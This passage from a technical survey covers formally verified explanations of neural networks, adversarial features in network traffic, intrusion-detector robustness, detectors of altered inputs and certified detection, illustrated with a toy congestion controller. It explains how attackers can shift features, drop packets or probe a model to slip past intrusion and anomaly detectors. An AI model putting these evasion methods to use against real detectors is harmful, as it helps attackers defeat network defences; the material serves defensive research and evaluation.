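| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Even the faster method needed almost three hours for one road sign. Anchors, a popular method that looks for a sufficient set by random sampling, took about a second or less, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. Anchors guarantees only that the decision will usually stay the same, so an explanation can fail this test because of one very rare counterexample. Sampling therefore cannot replace a proof, though the Anchors explanations may still be useful.

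Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels at once with a kind of proof that takes less computation. They use the linear formula that CROWN computes as a bound on the output, and calculate the most that each feature can lower the formula's value within its range. A group of features can safely vary together if these amounts add up to no more than the formula's value at the present input. Testing each pixel separately and freeing all those that passed would not be safe, because features that are harmless alone can be harmful together, like the two toy inputs at a radius of 0.4.

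For the toy controller at a radius of 0.3, the CROWN formula is

y ≥ (13/9)x₁ − (23/9)x₂ + 1/3.

At (0.9, 0.2) this gives a budget of about 1.12. Letting x₁ fall by 0.3 uses 0.43, and letting x₂ rise by 0.3 uses 0.77. The total of 1.20 is just over budget, so FAME would free the acknowledged share and keep latency growth. The true explanation at this radius is empty, so latency growth is included only because the bound is loose.

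An image classifier has one budget for each rival class, and finding the largest group of features that fits within every budget is a hard problem. FAME first takes the features that use the least budget. In a single round, this came within about nine pixels of the best possible choice. FAME starts by assuming that only a few features vary at once, which gives tighter formulas, and recomputes them after each round. A final run of VeriX+ with an exact verifier can remove any remaining redundant features.

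| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

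The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, and the experiments ran on an ordinary Apple processor. FAME was always faster than VeriX+, but its explanations were larger on one of the four networks, even after the exact run. This can happen because two subset-minimal explanations of the same decision can differ in size. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the exact run added over two minutes without changing the average size. Boumazouza and colleagues also used FAME to explain decisions of a small residual network on CIFAR-10. They believe no earlier formal method had handled this architecture.

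### Guarding against one dangerous mistake

A sufficient explanation rules out every other decision, including harmless ones. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, argue that this can waste effort. For a car, mistaking a stop sign for a no-passing sign is less serious than mistaking it for a 60 km/h limit. Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user choose which mistake to guard against.

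ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of the named class. It then uses binary search to find how many pixels, starting from the most sensitive, can vary together without the named class overtaking the correct one. This takes few queries, about ten for an MNIST digit.

| | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, time | GTSRB, pixels | GTSRB, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 472 | 700 s | 765 | 1,536 s |
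| ViTaX | 121 | 12 s | 31 | 47 s |

VeriX lists the pixels that must stay fixed, whereas ViTaX lists those that may vary. A longer ViTaX list is therefore a stronger guarantee, although the paper counts its shorter lists as an advantage. If 121 pixels can vary safely, the sufficient explanation is the other 663, and it protects against only one wrong label. VeriX left 312 pixels free and protected against every wrong label. ViTaX starts with the most sensitive pixels, which are the hardest to free, so freeing 121 of them may be a stronger result than freeing 121 background pixels. Still, the list of 31 pixels on GTSRB suggests that the classifier is fragile.

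The experiments also kept the listed pixels fixed and took the rest from images of the named class. On GTSRB, the classifier avoided the named mistake in 70% of trials with ViTaX's pixels and 93% with VeriX's. ViTaX's lower rate is expected, since the method does not guarantee that its pixels are sufficient.

The targeted question is often the natural one to ask about a controller. An operator may care little whether Pensieve picks the second or third bitrate, but care a great deal whether it might pick the highest when the buffer is nearly empty.

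### Networks whose features do not interact

A neural additive model gives every feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The model answers "yes" if the total of the features' contributions is at least zero. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that the smallest sufficient explanation is no longer hard to find in this design. Because no feature affects another's contribution, the verifier can work out separately how far each one could move the total towards the opposite answer.

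Suppose the total is 5 and four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6. Freeing the first two lowers it by at most 3, which leaves the answer unchanged. Freeing any three could lower it by at least 7, so the smallest explanation has two features. In general, the algorithm sorts the features by how much each could lower the total, then uses binary search to find how many it can free. The verifier only has to bound each contribution tightly enough to establish the order, and the number of queries to the full model grows with the logarithm of n.

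On a breast cancer dataset, the new method's explanations had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds. The one-at-a-time algorithm, trying the least sensitive features first, took 637 seconds and produced explanations with 16.3 features on average. On a credit dataset, the two methods' explanations were nearly equal in size, but the new method was three times as fast. On FICO HELOC, a second set of loan applications, the new method produced smaller explanations (5.6 features against 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds against 250).

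People usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network at many sample points. To test how reliable this is, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The resulting explanations were smaller and took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the credit dataset and 25% on HELOC. A function of one variable should be the easiest kind to sample, so this result is a stronger reason to distrust sampling than the results for Anchors.

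The toy controller is not additive, because both of its units combine the two inputs. Real controllers also need to combine inputs, since a lost packet means something different when latency is rising. Refaeli and colleagues studied models whose terms can each depend on several features. They proved that finding the smallest explanation becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if the number of features per term is bounded by a constant, but they found two ways around this.

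The first is to limit how the terms overlap. If the features fall into small groups that do not interact with each other, the algorithm can treat each group as one component. This gave smaller explanations than the one-at-a-time algorithm on each of nine datasets. For HELOC, an explanation contained 21% of the features instead of 55%, and took 710 seconds instead of about 3,000.

The second way is to require a stronger guarantee, one that holds even if each term uses a different value for a shared feature. Suppose one term is −2 when a feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another term is 3 at 0 and −2 at 1. The total is always 1, so the feature can safely vary. But if each term is minimized separately, the total is −4, and the method keeps the feature. The stronger guarantee is easier to compute and implies ordinary sufficiency. Its explanations were the smallest on only four of the nine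 datasets, though they were usually much faster to find.

These methods apply only to networks built this way from the start. An operator with a trained Aurora would have to train a replacement and check that it performs as well.

### Reading a robustness proof

An ordinary robustness proof contains information about which features the network uses. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, extract this information from the ranges that the verifier computes for each unit in the last hidden layer. Their tool, SuPFEx, looks for a small set of these units that is enough to prove the property. It estimates each unit's importance by multiplying its largest possible value by its weight in the final comparison. It then repeatedly disconnects the less important half of the candidates and checks whether the verifier can still prove the property.

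Very few units were necessary. The table gives the MNIST results for 500 images per network, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.02. Adversarial training uses deliberately altered images, and certified training favors networks whose robustness is easy to prove.

| Training | Properties proved | Units in the last hidden layer | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 297 | 256 | 2.2 |
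| Adversarial | 410 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Adversarial and certified | 447 | 250 | 7.4 |
| Certified | 482 | 128 | 5.8 |

Banerjee and colleagues mapped which pixels mattered to the most important unit by averaging its gradients over 100 random images from the region. With standard training, the unit responded partly to the background, even though the network was provably robust on that image. Adversarial training reduced this response. Certified training removed most of the background from the map, but also parts of the object. Combining the two methods gave the most sensible maps. A proof of robustness therefore does not show that a network has learned the right features. A provably robust network could still rely on an accidental cue, as the traffic classifiers did when they recognised a recording by its packet headers.

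The evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence from the unit counts. The gradients come from samples, so no proof covers them, and the researchers judged the maps by eye on representative images. The choice of verifier made little difference for the robustly trained networks, where two verifiers of different precision agreed on the most important unit in at least 97% of cases.

Disconnecting units also changes the network, as the toy controller shows. For inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, the first unit's output is at most 1 and has weight 2, while the second's is at most 0.5 and has weight −1. SuPFEx would disconnect the second unit, after which y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the proof is trivial. But only the second unit can make y negative, so without it the controller would never cut its rate. SuPFEx keeps the units that support the decision, but an engineer looking for possible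 failures also needs to know which units oppose it.

### Proofs about internal circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by switching parts off or replacing their values and testing the effect on examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. It can also prove that the agreement holds when values outside the circuit vary within set limits, and that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses. In experiments on vision models, these circuits were much more robust than those from standard methods.

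Nobody has anything comparable for the largest models, and even informal explanations of them are incomplete. Anthropic describes its early work as mapping the internal mechanisms of models. In 2025, its researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that their method for tracing circuits in a language model gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The company increasingly applies its methods to real models and has trained its language model Claude to translate internal activity into readable text.

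Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding individual units. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire that about 70% of a sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it would still be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because units can act in combination. The same difficulty arises in the toy controller at a radius of 0.4, even though it has only two inputs. Aurora's few hundred units are a far more realistic target for proof than a language model's hundreds of thousands.

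### Are proved explanations any use to a person?

The main objection to sufficient explanations is that they can be correct and still fail to explain anything. A list of 224 pixels is hard to take in, omits the direction in which each pixel matters, and depends on a chosen radius. Many of the pixels may be background, because a blank area has to stay blank for the digit to remain a 7.

A long explanation can accurately reflect the network. If changing any of 224 pixels could help to overturn the decision, a shorter list would be misleading and would lose the guarantee. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* reports that length also helps to identify wrong answers and images unlike the training data. But Boumazouza and colleagues compare explanations only by size once sufficiency is guaranteed. A smaller set is not always easier to understand, and only tests with users could show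 when it is.

The objection about length is much weaker for network controllers. Aurora has nine inputs, each meaningful to an engineer, and all the recent readings of one measurement can count as a single feature. An operator can use an explanation such as "The controller will not cut the rate as long as latency growth stays at 0.2." For each feature that stays in the explanation, a complete verifier also supplies a counterexample, such as x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1, showing how a change in that feature can reverse the decision.

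The choice of range is a more serious problem. In the toy example, the same decision has an empty explanation at a radius of 0.3, two possible explanations at 0.4 and one at 0.5. An engineer who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion. Computing explanations at several radii helps, because the radius at which a feature first becomes necessary indicates how much it matters. For a controller, the range can also be based on physical limits or logs, but a radius of 0.05 for every pixel has no such basis.

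A box of ranges usually includes combinations that never occur, such as a heavily congested link with no delay. A sufficient explanation still holds, because a guarantee for the whole box also covers the realistic part. However, these combinations can make the explanation longer than necessary, because the verifier may keep a feature that matters only for impossible inputs.

Even a short explanation over a sensible range is easy to misread. If an explanation is sufficient, the decision holds while the listed features stay the same, but it may not change when they do. At a radius of 0.4, latency growth is a sufficient explanation for the toy controller, yet the controller still does not cut its rate if latency growth alone rises to 0.6. Jacobs and colleagues tested the VPN classifier by overwriting the three bytes in the surrogate tree, and this had no effect. That result would not have refuted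 a sufficient explanation, because other bytes could also have been sufficient.

To change the decision without leaving the stated range, an attacker has to alter at least one feature in every sufficient explanation. Over the full range, the toy controller at (0.9, 0.2) has only one subset-minimal explanation, the latency reading, so an attacker cannot make it cut its rate without changing that reading, no matter how many acknowledgements they drop.

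## Finding and detecting adversarial features

Before deployment, an engineer can calculate how far an attacker would have to alter the latency reading to make the toy congestion controller cut its rate, which shows how exploitable the feature is. Recognising an altered reading while the system runs is a separate and harder task, because the detector has no access to the true reading.

### How far a reading has to move

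A feature's robustness radius is the greatest distance it can move, with the other features fixed, before the decision changes. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the decision is again "do not cut the rate". The acknowledged share, x₁, has no finite radius at this input because changing it alone cannot cause a cut. With x₁ fixed at 0.9, y = 1.9 − 3x₂, so the controller cuts its rate once latency growth, x₂, passes about 0.633. The radius of latency growth is about 0.633 − 0.2 = 0.433.

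An attacker who can drop packets as well as delay them needs less delay. If x₁ falls by r and x₂ rises by r, then

y = 2(0.7 − 2r) − 0.1 = 1.3 − 4r,

which becomes negative when r exceeds 0.325. Dropping packets has no effect on the decision by itself, but here it reduces the necessary change in latency by a quarter. A list of single-feature radii would make the acknowledged share look harmless, so an engineer should also test features in pairs or groups.

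Each feature's radius depends on the input. Suppose the link is congested, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, and an attacker wants the sender to keep flooding it. Without interference, y = −0.3 and the controller cuts its rate. If the attacker drops more packets until x₁ reaches 0.2, both units become inactive and the controller does not change its rate. The feature that had no radius in good conditions has a radius of 0.3 here, because of the fault that keeps the controller from responding to a collapsing link.

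For a real network, an engineer can use a complete verifier to find a radius by binary search. The first query checks whether the decision holds while one feature moves by up to half its range, and each later query tries a larger or smaller distance depending on the previous result. Ten queries locate the radius to within about a thousandth of the range. Aurora's nine inputs would take 90 queries for each recorded state, and its 36 pairs of inputs would take another 360.

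### Predictive but fragile patterns

An engineer can use a radius to find where a network is fragile, but not to explain why training made it so. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of the fragility comes from the data. They use "feature" more broadly, for any number f(x) that a network could compute from the input, such as how furry an image looks. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and scale f to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.

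Suppose a feature f is +1 for 90% of hostile flows and −1 for 90% of ordinary ones, where a flow is one exchange of packets between two machines. If the label y is +1 for hostile flows and −1 for ordinary ones, the average of y·f is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is very useful. But if an attacker can set f, the worst case for y·f is −1 every time, and the feature always indicates the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so the network will rely on the feature anyway.

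To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each photograph in CIFAR-10. They altered each image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target, then gave it that label. To a person, nearly all the new labels looked wrong. Yet a network trained on these images labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all images from one class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would mislabel the test images, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images.

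The researchers also built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this dataset produced a network with considerable robustness. The theory also explains why an alteration computed for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same fragile patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile patterns don't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that instead exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Retraining may remove a bug, but the network will learn a fragile pattern again unless the data or the training method changes.

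The time-to-live shortcut that Trustee revealed in traffic classifiers was also predictive and easy to alter, but it held only in one recording. A fragile pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, can hold in all real traffic, so testing on a second network would not reveal it.

### What an attacker can change in traffic

An attacker can usually change each pixel of an image separately, and the result is still an image. Network traffic is much less flexible because the packets must remain valid, the attack must still work, and the attacker cannot control how the victim's machine replies. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that any delays must be small enough to escape notice.

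Features also depend on one another. A flow of ten packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. An attack that lowers the average to 400 without changing the packet or byte count produces feature values that no real flow could have. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that none of its five attacks enforces such relationships.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested four intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017, with more realistic limits on the attacker. The attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, mostly the number, size and timing of its own packets. Server replies, TCP flags and protocol fields stayed fixed. The size of a change is given by ε, where 0.2 roughly doubles a typical feature and 0.5 multiplies it by about five.

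Zaro set each model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary flows. The table gives the share of hostile flows that each model caught under the most successful attack at each limit. The last column covers attack families that Zaro left out of training. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees, and the last two models are neural networks.

| Model | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.2 | Changes of 0.5 | Unseen families |
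|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The tree models' resistance was not due to a weak search. Zaro also solved the exact problem by mixed-integer programming and proved that, for at least 99.8% of the flows tested, no allowed change of up to 0.2 could get past either tree model. Zaro suspects, but has not confirmed, that the trees rely on features the attacker cannot change. The last column shows that this resistance is a poor guide to how the models handle new kinds of attack.

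Even with these limits, most of the altered records were impossible. Zaro checked eight identities, such as that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration, and on average 74% to 93% of the records broke them, depending on the attack. Recomputing the dependent features after every step barely changed the results. This is reassuring for these tests, but it doesn't prove that a real sequence of packets exists for every record.

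Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion about trees. On traffic from smart devices, their random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% after changes of 0.01, while a convolutional network's accuracy remained at 95.5%. They recommend convolutional networks for hostile environments.

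The datasets and scales differ, but the choice of features probably explains part of the disagreement. Raj and colleagues' inputs included each flow's identifier, source port and timestamp, all of which Zaro removed. A random forest can learn from timestamps when each attack took place in the recording, and a tiny shift in a timestamp may then move a flow across a threshold. An attacker has no reason to make such a change and often can't. If this happened, the 73-point drop reflects the choice of inputs more than a weakness of random forests. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, similarly found that common robustness metrics poorly predict performance under real attack.

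### Intrusion detectors with proved properties

Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* that attacks on statistical summaries, such as average packet size, rarely correspond to well-formed traffic. The same researchers largely avoid such summaries in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (2025). Their intrusion detectors read the size, timing, flags and direction of the first few packets in a flow, along with the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same machines.

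An engineer can write global properties about such inputs. One property concerns scans by nmap, a tool that probes a machine for open ports. It requires the neural network to label a flow hostile whenever the previous flow was very recent and the first three packets are close in size to those nmap produces, regardless of the other features. The researchers wrote these properties in Vehicle, a specification language that passes queries to Marabou.

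After ordinary training, the network satisfied none of the nmap properties, even over narrower regions. Flood and colleagues then searched those regions for inputs that the network mislabelled, added them to the training data with the right label, and retrained the network. The verifier could then prove the properties. Checking all the properties of a network with 44,000 parameters took about eight minutes. Checking a single property took 41 seconds on that network and five and a half hours on one with 2.8 million parameters.

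The extra training data also helped on unfamiliar traffic. A network trained on denial-of-service attacks from 2017 had an F1 score of 0.56 on a 2018 dataset. Training on the global properties raised this to 0.91. The researchers also trained a network to keep its label under small changes around each training example, and verified that it did, but its score was only 0.58, so proving this property was of little practical use.

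The proofs cover only part of the traffic, so some attacks have no proof against them. The verified properties for hostile traffic applied to 66% of the denial-of-service flows in the training data and 83% in the test data. The properties for harmless traffic applied to only 2% to 7% of the harmless flows. People also have to write the properties by hand, and some properties took more than 40 rounds of finding a counterexample, deciding that no real flow could look like that, and revising the property.

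Flood and colleagues used the same verifier to find exploitable features in a model that detects SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. They started with a hostile flow and let the attacker only increase its features, by delaying packets, padding them or turning on flags. They then raised the limits on these increases until the verifier found a version that the model would let through. Delaying packets was by far the most effective, padding needed much larger changes, and flags alone never worked, so packet timing is the measurement that the model's operator can trust least. This ranking is specific to that model, and analysing each flow took about 12 hours on a laptop.

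Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues use interval bounds, a faster but less precise method, in *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation*.

### Four ways to spot an altered input

A detector of altered inputs computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold using unaltered inputs. If 1% of these inputs cross it, the false-positive rate is 1%. Moving the threshold to catch more altered inputs also produces more false alarms.

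**Internal activations.** An altered input may look normal but produce unusual values inside the network. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues record one layer's activations for the training images, then score a new image by comparing its activations with those of its nearest neighbours. A later version follows the input through every layer and measures its distance from typical members of each class. They report that the original version removes most wrong predictions when the attacker doesn't know about the detector, but they give no error rates. A related detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false-positive rate of up to 20% on CIFAR-10 and missed up to 19% of altered images.

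**Reconstruction.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If trained only on genuine inputs, it should rebuild unusual ones badly, so the score is the reconstruction error. For the toy controller, suppose genuine readings always lie near the line x₁ = 1 − x₂/2, because loss and delay rise together. A simple autoencoder would then move every input to the nearest point on the line. The genuine reading (0.9, 0.2) is on the line, so it scores 0. If an attacker only delays packets and produces (0.9, 0.7), the controller cuts its rate, but the score is 0.22, which a threshold of 0.1 would catch. An attacker who knows about the detector can also drop some packets and produce (0.7, 0.6). The controller still cuts its rate, since y = −0.1, but the score is 0.

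Zaro trained an autoencoder on ordinary network flows to recognise hostile ones. A randomly chosen hostile flow had about a 90% chance of scoring as more anomalous than a random ordinary one, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the autoencoder caught only 4.6% of hostile flows on average across the attack families. Ordinary traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, and most hostile flows looked no stranger than the oddest 1% of ordinary flows.

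**Transformed copies.** Small adversarial changes often stop working if the input is changed slightly again. Xu and colleagues (2018) compare the network's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, such as one with fewer colours. Roth and colleagues (2019) add random noise instead. The score is how much the output changes. In the toy example, an attacker might raise latency growth to 0.64, just enough for a cut. Rounding the reading to 0.6 makes y positive again, and the detector raises an alarm because the two answers differ. An attacker who knows about the rounding would choose 0.66, which rounds to 0.7 and gives a cut both times. A genuine reading of 0.64 would cause a false alarm.

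An attacker who doesn't have the network's weights may have to probe it. One of Zaro's attacks changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score. Two passes over 42 features can take 168 trials for a single flow. A defender can look for this probing by storing recent inputs, measuring how far each new input is from the closest stored one, and raising an alarm after a run of near-duplicates. The attacker can avoid this by training a substitute network and probing that instead, but such attacks were weaker in Zaro's tests. With changes of 0.5, the convolutional network caught 75.8% of flows altered using a substitute, compared with 18.7% when the attacker could query it directly. Query tracking is less suitable for a congestion controller, because genuine readings on a steady link are also near-duplicates.

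### Why most alarms are false

Altered inputs are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a busy link carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are altered. A detector that catches 95% of these and has a false-positive rate of 1% gives:

- 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct alarms;
- 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, and catching all 1,000 altered flows would hardly raise that share. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm for every 10,500 ordinary flows. A rate of 20%, like that of Raghuram and colleagues' detector, would mean two million false alarms a day.

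Thresholds also become outdated. When Zaro set them on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic from the same recordings, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On the busy link, this would add 40,000 to 60,000 false alarms a day.

Controllers have the same problem because they act so often. CMARS makes 20 decisions a second for each slice, so a false alarm rate of 1% means one every five seconds, far too often to hand over control each time. Unusual network conditions tend to last, so false alarms probably come in clusters. Waiting for several alarms in a row would then help less than if false alarms were independent.

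### Is detection easier than classification?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect altered inputs than to classify them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. In the paper, a detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε for a genuine input if it labels that input correctly and, for every alteration of up to ε, either rejects the altered input or labels it correctly.

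Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

The search always succeeds because the genuine input, which the detector accepts, lies within ε/2 of the received one. Any other input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the genuine input. The detector is robust at that distance, so if it accepts the input, the label is right.

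Suppose a detector reads only latency growth. It labels readings up to 0.3 "fine" and readings from 0.7 "congested", and rejects everything between. If the genuine readings are 0.2 and 0.8, no alteration of up to 0.4 can make it give the wrong label. When the new classifier receives 0.4, it searches from 0.2 to 0.6 for readings that the detector accepts. It finds only those from 0.2 to 0.3, so it returns "fine". The classifier can correct any alteration of up to 0.2.

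The search can take too long to be practical on a large image network, so Tramèr offers this as a way to check published results. A claim that a detector is robust at distance ε implies that a slow classifier can be equally robust at ε/2, and researchers have much more experience with what robust classifiers can achieve. He compared 14 detectors with the best classifiers of the time, and 12 implied a classifier far better than any of them. The table shows four of the 14, including one by Miller and colleagues (2019). Accuracy here means the share of images that satisfy the definition of robustness.

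| Detector | Images | Distance ε | Detector's implied accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 in total | at least 56% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 in total | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

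Most of these results came from tests with fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Many published detectors have since failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could replace an image of one digit with an image of another, so their error rates must have been low because the attack was too weak.

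The reduction does not prove that any of the 12 results is wrong, because a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, since robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of training data than by computing time, and his construction needs no extra data.

The argument is also weaker for network traffic because it assumes that distance is the same in both directions. An attacker can often delay a packet but cannot make it arrive earlier. The classifier would have to search backwards from a delayed flow, and could find flows that the attacker could never have produced from the genuine one. The detector's guarantee doesn't cover those flows. Detection could therefore be much easier than classification for this kind of attacker, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

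One practical response is to train a detector against attackers who target it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this with inputs designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. The classifier stays the same, so it loses no accuracy on the inputs that reach it. However, the detector's robustness still depends on the attacks used in training.

### Certified detection and its cost

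A certified detector comes with a proof that covers every alteration up to a stated size, including those by an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works. Tramèr's argument also works in reverse, showing how to build such a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. If an altered input lies up to ε from the genuine one, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that point correctly. If the classifier mislabels the altered input, the two labels differ and the detector rejects it.

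At (0.9, 0.2), the toy controller's decision stays the same under changes of up to 0.325 in both readings. A detector built in this way would therefore catch any alteration of up to 0.65 that causes a cut. But at the genuine input (0.9, 0.4), a change of just over 0.175 in both readings causes a cut. The detector would reject this input, as it would every genuine input that lies too close to a change of decision.

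A certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a proved accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) had a proved accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255, and it did not need a slow search. This is a gain, but for nearly two-thirds of the images, the detector either handled the genuine image wrongly or could not rule out a successful attack on it.

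Networks too large for exact verification can use randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and takes a vote. If a share p of the copies get the winning label, and σ is the size of the noise, no alteration with a total length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.13. The system has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and a single decision can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. Rejecting every input with too small an R turns the classifier into a detector.

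*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to traffic analysis. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) extended it to attackers who pad packets, delay them and insert dummy packets at the same time. On six models and two datasets, *CertTA* reports stronger guarantees against such attacks than earlier methods.

A certificate can still cover the wrong set of changes. When Flood and colleagues applied BARS to one of their verified networks, the noise made most features negative, which is impossible in a real flow. The certified distances were larger than the whole valid range, so they gave no information about where real alterations would succeed.

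*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to intrusion detectors built on language models. With the usual training, the method failed on RT-IoT2022, a dataset Li uses to test its limits. With more noise in training, certified accuracy reached 76% for one model and 69% for another. An operator who rejected every flow without a certificate would therefore get an alarm or a wrong label for 24% to 31% of similar flows, which is at least 2.4 million a day on a link that carries 10 million of them.

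## What verification has found in learned network controllers

A controller's actions change the conditions it faces next, so an engineer may care less about one wrong action than about whether the controller recovers from it. Since 2019, researchers have gone from checking single decisions in hand-picked situations to proving how a controller behaves over unlimited time and comparing its decisions across wide ranges of inputs.

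### Situations with an obvious right answer

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues built the first of these tools, Verily, on top of the verifier Marabou. They described situations in which the right action is obvious, then used Marabou to search for an input that makes the controller do something else.

One of the systems tested with Verily was DeepRM, a deep network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. At each step it either starts a queued job or waits. The test cluster had ten units each of processor and memory. A small job needed one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needed the whole cluster for 20 steps. Verily proved that DeepRM always starts a lone large job when the cluster is idle. But it found some inputs for which DeepRM waits even though half the cluster is free and five small jobs are queued, and others for which DeepRM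 tries to start jobs on a full cluster. DeepRM reads the cluster's state as a kind of picture, so many different input values describe the same load. Differences that exist only for display were enough to trigger a bad decision.

Pensieve was harder to test because throughput multiplied by download time must equal the chunk size, and Marabou cannot handle a product of two variables. Kazak and colleagues therefore fixed the download times and limited throughput to matching values, which took 160 queries for each requirement. The first requirement was that Pensieve choose the highest bitrate when one chunk remains, the buffer is fairly full and recent downloads were fast. The second was that it choose the lowest bitrate when the buffer is almost empty and downloads are slow. Pensieve violated both requirements, and in 55 of the counterexamples to the first, it chose the lowest bitrate.

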